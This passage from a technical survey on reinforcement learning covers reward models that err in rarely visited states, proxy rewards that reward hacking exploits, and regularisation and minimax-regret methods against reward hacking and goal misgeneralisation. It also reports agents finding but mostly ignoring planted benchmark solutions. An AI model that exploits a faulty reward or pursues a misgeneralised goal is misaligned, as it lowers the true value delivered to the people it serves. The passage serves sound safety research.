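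In the grid worlds, methods that learned the original task more slowly tended to adapt faster. One explanation is that broad exploration takes time but prepares the agent for change. Another is that a network that has not fully settled on one task is easier to retrain, regardless of what it has explored. To account for the second explanation, the paper adds a score that penalises poor performance on the original task, and NoisyNets did well on that score too. In the walking task, by contrast, agents that learned the original task faster also adapted faster.

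The comparison of recovery times counted only runs that mastered both the original and the changed task, which favours a method that usually fails but is quick when it succeeds. The exploration bonuses also stayed on after the change, so the experiment cannot show whether a method did well because it had explored more beforehand or because it was still exploring.

All the changes affected how the environment works, not the reward function, but making the lava harmless resembles increasing the reward in a rarely visited state. An agent that has learned to walk around the lava has no reason to try the new shortcut, just as home has no reason to look for a new reward in state 4. Some methods found the shortcut and improved on their earlier performance, while others never did. Continued exploration can therefore matter even when the agent's results show no sign of a change.

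### Language-model agents

Two 2026 studies address similar questions about agents built on large language models. Both changed what the agents could find in their environment but kept each task's goal the same, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward changes.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained small models on ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent must find and move objects. Some training runs rewarded the agent for completing a task, while others set no task and rewarded it for the share of locations, objects and possible actions it discovered. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, on the original household.

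| Task runs per exploration run | Success when starting the task at once | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration runs only | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| 1 to 5 | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| 3 to 1 | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 to 1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 to 1 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Task runs only | 84.6% | 84.3% |

As in the maze, training with a modest share of exploration worked best. The agents with mixed training were also more robust when Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what the agent had to do before using them, or added similar objects as distractions. Those that explored before starting the task had the highest success rate and the smallest decline. Of these changes, moving an object is most like relocating the goal, but the agent still has the same instruction and can read where things are as it looks around.

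Exploring first lowered one agent's success rate when it used notes from only ten steps of exploration, probably because the notes were too incomplete to be a good guide. Task training alone made Qwen3-4B explore less, and its average coverage across three environments fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from November 2025, covered 89.5% without this special training, so the small models' low coverage is not a general limit of language-model agents.

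Exploration helps only if the agent uses what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents saw the solution advertised in over 90% of runs but used it in under 7%.

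Some of these agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, in which case the figures overstate how often agents overlook useful discoveries. But how often agents used the solution also depended on how much they reasoned. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11% to 37% of runs. Among runs in which it had found the solution, use rose from 18% to 46%, so finding the solution more often does not fully explain the increase.

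## Rewards that are wrong or untested in rare situations

Most of the agents discussed so far trained on a correct reward that changed later. A reward can also be wrong from the start, because the designer fitted it to data or checked it mainly in common situations. The agent then trains on a proxy reward, but the true reward its policy earns is what matters.

### A small average error can hide a large one

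Suppose a designer trains a reward model, a program that predicts rewards, on labelled states from runs of the policy home. The true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0), but the model predicts (1, 0, 0, 2). Home spends 1% of its time in state 4, so the average error on home's visits is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Under the predicted reward, home has a return of 0.72 and far has a return of 1.30. An agent that trains on this reward therefore learns far, whose true return is 0.10, instead of home, whose true return is 0.70. An error of 1.02 in state 4, or about 0.01 on average over home's visits, would have been enough to make far look better.

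A limit on the average error is a weighted ℓ1 limit, with weights equal to the visit frequencies d₀(s) of the policy that supplied the data. By the earlier formula for weighted limits, an average error of at most δ can overstate a policy's return by at most

δ × largest d(s)/d₀(s)

The table applies this bound with δ = 0.02.

| Policy | Most that home's data can overstate its return | Most that the even mixture's data can overstate its return |
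|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| Far | 1.20 | 0.039 |

In the example, the predicted return of far exceeds its true return by exactly 1.20, the most the bound allows. If the data came from the even mixture, an average error of 0.02 would limit the error in state 4 to 0.07, which is too small to mislead the agent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on human preferences. Training shifts the model towards answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that the trained language model will behave well. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true reward that the resulting policy earns.

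A proxy can correlate strongly with the true reward and still favour the worst option. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability before training | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the correlation between proxy reward and true value is 0.88, and the average true value is 0.74. A model that fully optimises the proxy always gives answer 3, which lowers the true value to 0.40.

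### When exploration hurts and labels help

An agent tends to exploit a faulty reward sooner if it encounters that reward more often. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), wrong rewards for outputs that are improbable under the initial policy barely affect policy-gradient training. In the three-answer example, suppose the model gives each answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.033 for answer 1 and 0.002 for answer 3, so training at first moves mostly towards answer 1, the best answer. With exact gradients, training would still eventually settle on answer 3, but a run that stops early may avoid it.

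Broad exploration removes this accidental protection. An agent that never enters state 4 keeps following home and earns 0.70, while one that explores thoroughly finds the false reward of 2, switches to far and earns 0.10.

The same exploration would help if the designer labelled the new states correctly. The labels can be rough, because any predicted reward below 1.02 in state 4 makes home the best policy again. If each label has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 16 labels exceeds 1.02 only about once in 40,000 attempts. Collecting 16 labels from state 4 would take about 1,600 steps under home but only about 27 under far, which visits that state more often.

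Reweighting old labels is a weaker remedy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy shifts, giving more weight to samples that the current policy would produce more often than the original policy. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it requires the original policy's probability for every sample. When an agent moves from home to far, each label from state 4 counts 60 times. A hundred labels from home give the designer roughly as much information about far as three labels from far would. There is a 37% chance that none of the hundred came from state 4, in which case reweighting cannot reveal the error.

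New labels also have to address the particular mistake. *CriticHack* (2026) tested reward models for robots and found that one of them, Robometer, could reward the right action on the wrong object, because it accounted for the task but not for which object the instruction named. The paper recommends adding training examples that show the same action on another object in the scene. More footage of ordinary successes would not provide such examples.

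*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more general guarantee for feedback when the true return of a run is a weighted sum of known features. Total regret over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on average regret. When states share features, feedback about one state can correct the reward in others. If every state had a separate feature, state 4 would still need its own labels.

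### Staying close to behaviour that has been checked

When rare states have no labels, an agent can stay close to behaviour that the designer already trusts. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises this proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

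The faulty reward in the four-state example, (1, 0, 0, 2), meets their requirement. When states are weighted by home's visits, its correlation with the true reward is 0.91, but far earns 0.60 less than home. When they are weighted by the even mixture's visits, the correlation is −0.01, so the designer would notice the problem immediately.

Their method, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), penalises the agent for visiting different states and actions from the reference policy. The penalty is proportional to the square root of

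χ² = Σ d(s)²/d₀(s) − 1

This distance is zero for the reference policy itself. From home to far it is 35.5, almost entirely because of state 4.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, prepares the agent for a whole set of possible true rewards. First rescale the proxy p and the true reward R so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's visits. The uncertainty set contains every R whose correlation with p is ρ. Liu, Sun and Zheng find the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same answer. Every reward in the set has the form

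R = ρp + √(1 − ρ²) u

where u has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with p. The adversary controls only u. Let P be the policy's return under p. The policy's return under R is the average of R(s)d(s)/d₀(s) over the reference policy's visits. The part of the ratio d(s)/d₀(s) equal to 1 + P·p(s) is uncorrelated with u, and the remainder has a mean square of χ² − P². The worst u is proportional to minus this remainder, so

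worst-case return = ρP − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − P²)

With home as the reference, far's worst-case return on the original scale is 0.603 below home's. Under the true reward in the example, far's return is 0.600 below home's, so the true reward is almost the worst one in the set for far. The robust agent would switch to far only if the correlation were above 0.98.

If the reference policy never visits a state, the correlation does not restrict the reward there, and the worst case has no limit. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits, which rules out broad exploration beyond them. Training works as follows:

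1. Run the reference policy and measure the average and standard deviation of the proxy.
2. Run the current policy and rescale its proxy rewards.
3. Train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and convert its output into an estimate of d/d₀.
4. Estimate P and χ², improve the policy with PPO, and return to step 2.

The third step is hardest in rare states. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO trained its discriminator too briefly, so its agents still entered states that the reference policy had not covered. Their bound on the error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

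They tested the method on five tasks with faulty proxies. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards average speed, but the designer wants short commutes. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. The chatbot task uses scores from a small language model instead of a larger one. The worst-case scores use the rescaled reward and leave out visits to states that the reference policy did not cover.

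| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

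The robust method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. In the pandemic task, ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by definition. The comparison of true rewards is biased toward ORPO because its penalty was tuned on the true reward, which a designer would not normally know.

The worst-case scores also show that the robust agents did not fully optimise their own objective. The reference policy has a worst-case score of 0, because its P and χ² are both zero. An agent could get the same score by copying that policy, but the robust agents scored below 0 in all five tasks.

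Results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. In the tomato task, the robust agent earned 8.24 when it trained with ρ = 0.4, but only 0.13 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.37 with ρ = 0.9, while the reference policy earned 5.96. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating ρ from a sample of true-reward labels. In the four-state example, this estimate fails whenever the sample misses state 4, because the proxy and the true reward then agree on every labelled state, the estimated correlation is 1, and the penalty disappears.

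Penalising visits to unfamiliar states can also block real improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in several gridworlds: a safe policy, one that exploited the faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward first. For example, suppose that policy raises the observed return by 0.1 at a distance of 0.2 from the safe policy, while the exploit raises it by 0.4 at a distance of 0.3. The weight would have to be below 0.5 for the policy trained on the true reward to beat the safe one, and above 3 for it to beat the exploit.

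### Removing reward differences that do not affect behaviour

Liu, Summa and colleagues removed potential-based shaping from the reward in the earlier robot tests. Such shaping also makes uncertainty sets larger than necessary. In their simplest example, two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects behaviour, so the square of possible reward pairs reduces to a line of differences from −1 to 1.

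Their main theorem is that replacing each group of rewards that differ only by shaping with one representative leaves every policy's worst-case return the same. This requires the shaping to add nothing to the total return, which they ensure by setting the potential to zero at the start. Later steps must then cancel whatever shaping adds at one step. Without that correction, keeping only the difference as the first action's reward in the two-action example, with 0 for the second, would lower the worst-case return of always taking the first action from 0 to −1.

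Since the worst-case returns are the same, an agent that optimised perfectly would gain nothing from the projection. It helps by making the optimisation easier. In a MiniGrid test, an adversary searched for the worst reward in small, noisy steps. Without the projection, a sizeable part of each step went into changes that didn't affect the ranking of policies. The projection removed almost all of these changes, and the agent reached a substantially higher worst-case return.

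For larger tasks, Liu, Summa and colleagues extend the earlier robustness results for entropy bonuses and reference-policy penalties to the projected nominal reward. They train a neural network to find the potential whose shaping, when subtracted from the nominal reward, leaves the smallest remainder, as measured in the uncertainty set. The agent then trains on this remainder with PPO as usual.

Their method earned 9% to 108% more under the original reward across eight tasks, which included Atari games and a robot hand. Because these gains appeared even without a reward change, they probably reflect easier learning as well as robustness. The researchers also trained agents on the faulty Walker2d reward and gradually added back the removed shaping. With half of it back, the true return was −207, between the earlier results of −188 with the shaping removed and −260 with it left in. A random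 potential gave −226 ± 37, a range that includes −260 and nearly reaches the learned potential's −188, so the evidence for this particular projection is weaker than the evidence that shaping matters.

The projection cannot correct an error that changes which policy is best. The false reward of 2 in state 4 makes far look better than home, and any reward that ranks policies the same way has the same fault. The network also learns the potential from the current policy's runs, so it has little data on rarely visited states.

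### Training levels that rarely expose the wrong goal

Rare situations can also be whole environments, called levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the mouse still competently runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The reward is correct throughout, but few training levels test whether the mouse has learned the right goal.

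The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. A level is revealing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best true return there. In every other level, any policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. Revealing levels make up a share q of the training levels and a share β of the levels after deployment. Training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance τ of the maximum. If q is at most τ, this can be a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere and falls more than βC short of the best return after deployment.

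In the proof, the policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most q. After deployment, it loses more than C in each revealing level. With q = 0.01, τ = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses on average at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 after deployment. The theorem shows that training may accept such a policy, but not how likely training is to find one.

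The second theorem applies minimax regret, the criterion discussed earlier for uncertain rewards, to levels instead of rewards. If a policy's maximum regret across levels is within τ of the smallest achievable, its return is within τ of the best for every possible mix of levels, however rare the revealing levels were in training. This is because the agent can observe which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within τ of that minimum has a regret of at most τ in every level, and therefore at most τ on average over any mix. If the agent cannot observe the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

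Maximising the lowest return would not work, because walls cut off the cheese in some mazes. Every policy earns 0 in such a maze, so an adversary that minimises return can always choose it, and improving in other mazes does not raise the agent's lowest return. Regret is also 0 in a blocked maze, so an adversary that maximises regret looks for a different one. In the experiments, agents trained to maximise their lowest return did not become competent in any kind of level.

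### The cheese experiment and the remaining failures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated 13×13 mazes in which each square had a 25% chance of being a wall. They varied the share of training mazes with randomly placed cheese from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training drew new mazes from this fixed mix. The regret-based methods trained on a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret. One of them, ACCEL, also edited the stored mazes to create similar ones. The researchers then tested the agents on 256 mazes with randomly placed cheese.

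The researchers ran the same comparison in two other environments. In one, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the other, the agent needed keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed.

| Environment | Revealing levels needed by ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
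| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares than ordinary training |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares, except ACCEL with estimated regret |

The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But exact regret required a program that solved each maze, which would not be available for most real tasks. Regret-based training also took longer for the two cheese environments, 80 minutes compared with 40.

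Each regret-based method still failed when revealing levels were rare enough, because it could store only levels it had found. When the training mix had no revealing levels, the standard version of ACCEL failed because its edits never moved the cheese, but a version that could move the cheese succeeded. In tests with the cheese at 122 positions in one maze, some trained agents still did badly at certain positions.

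The methods had a more basic problem in keys and chests. Without exact regret, they estimated it by comparing the agent's current return in a level with its best return there so far. If the agent has never done well in a level, the two returns are close and the estimate is low, even if the agent could have done much better. High returns were hard to reach by chance in the revealing levels, where chests were scarce. ACCEL therefore concentrated on the wrong levels and did worse than ordinary training.

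The theorem and the experiments both assume that the reward is correct in rare levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong there. Regret-based training could then make the agent perform worse. Under the faulty reward (1, 0, 0, 2), home appears to have a regret of 0.58, so a regret-maximising adversary would focus training on state 4, and the agent would move to far and lose 0.60 of true return. Seeking out rare situations helps when the reward there is reliable, but otherwise it is safer to stay near a reference policy. A designer can get both benefits by having a person label the situations with high estimated regret before training continues.

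### Goals that training leaves undecided

If no training level distinguishes the true goal from the wrong one, the reward cannot determine which goal the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026) study this case in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in an 8×8 maze. An agent can do this perfectly by seeking either red objects or crosses. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 96 then trained on a second object, which was sometimes the same as the first.

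The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that had never appeared together in training.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second object's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

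The second stage resembles a goal relocation followed by relearning. An agent can master the new goal and still pursue the old one in situations that the new training did not cover, and its return on the new task would not reveal this. Brown and Young measured choices between objects, not the regret that such leftover preferences would cause. Unlike the cheese experiment, their study also did not vary the share of revealing mazes.

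To predict the agents' preferences, they built a small model that represents an agent by a few variables and simulates how each training stage would change those variables. The model predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. A designer could use such predictions to choose which revealing levels to add to training, including ones that random sampling would rarely produce.
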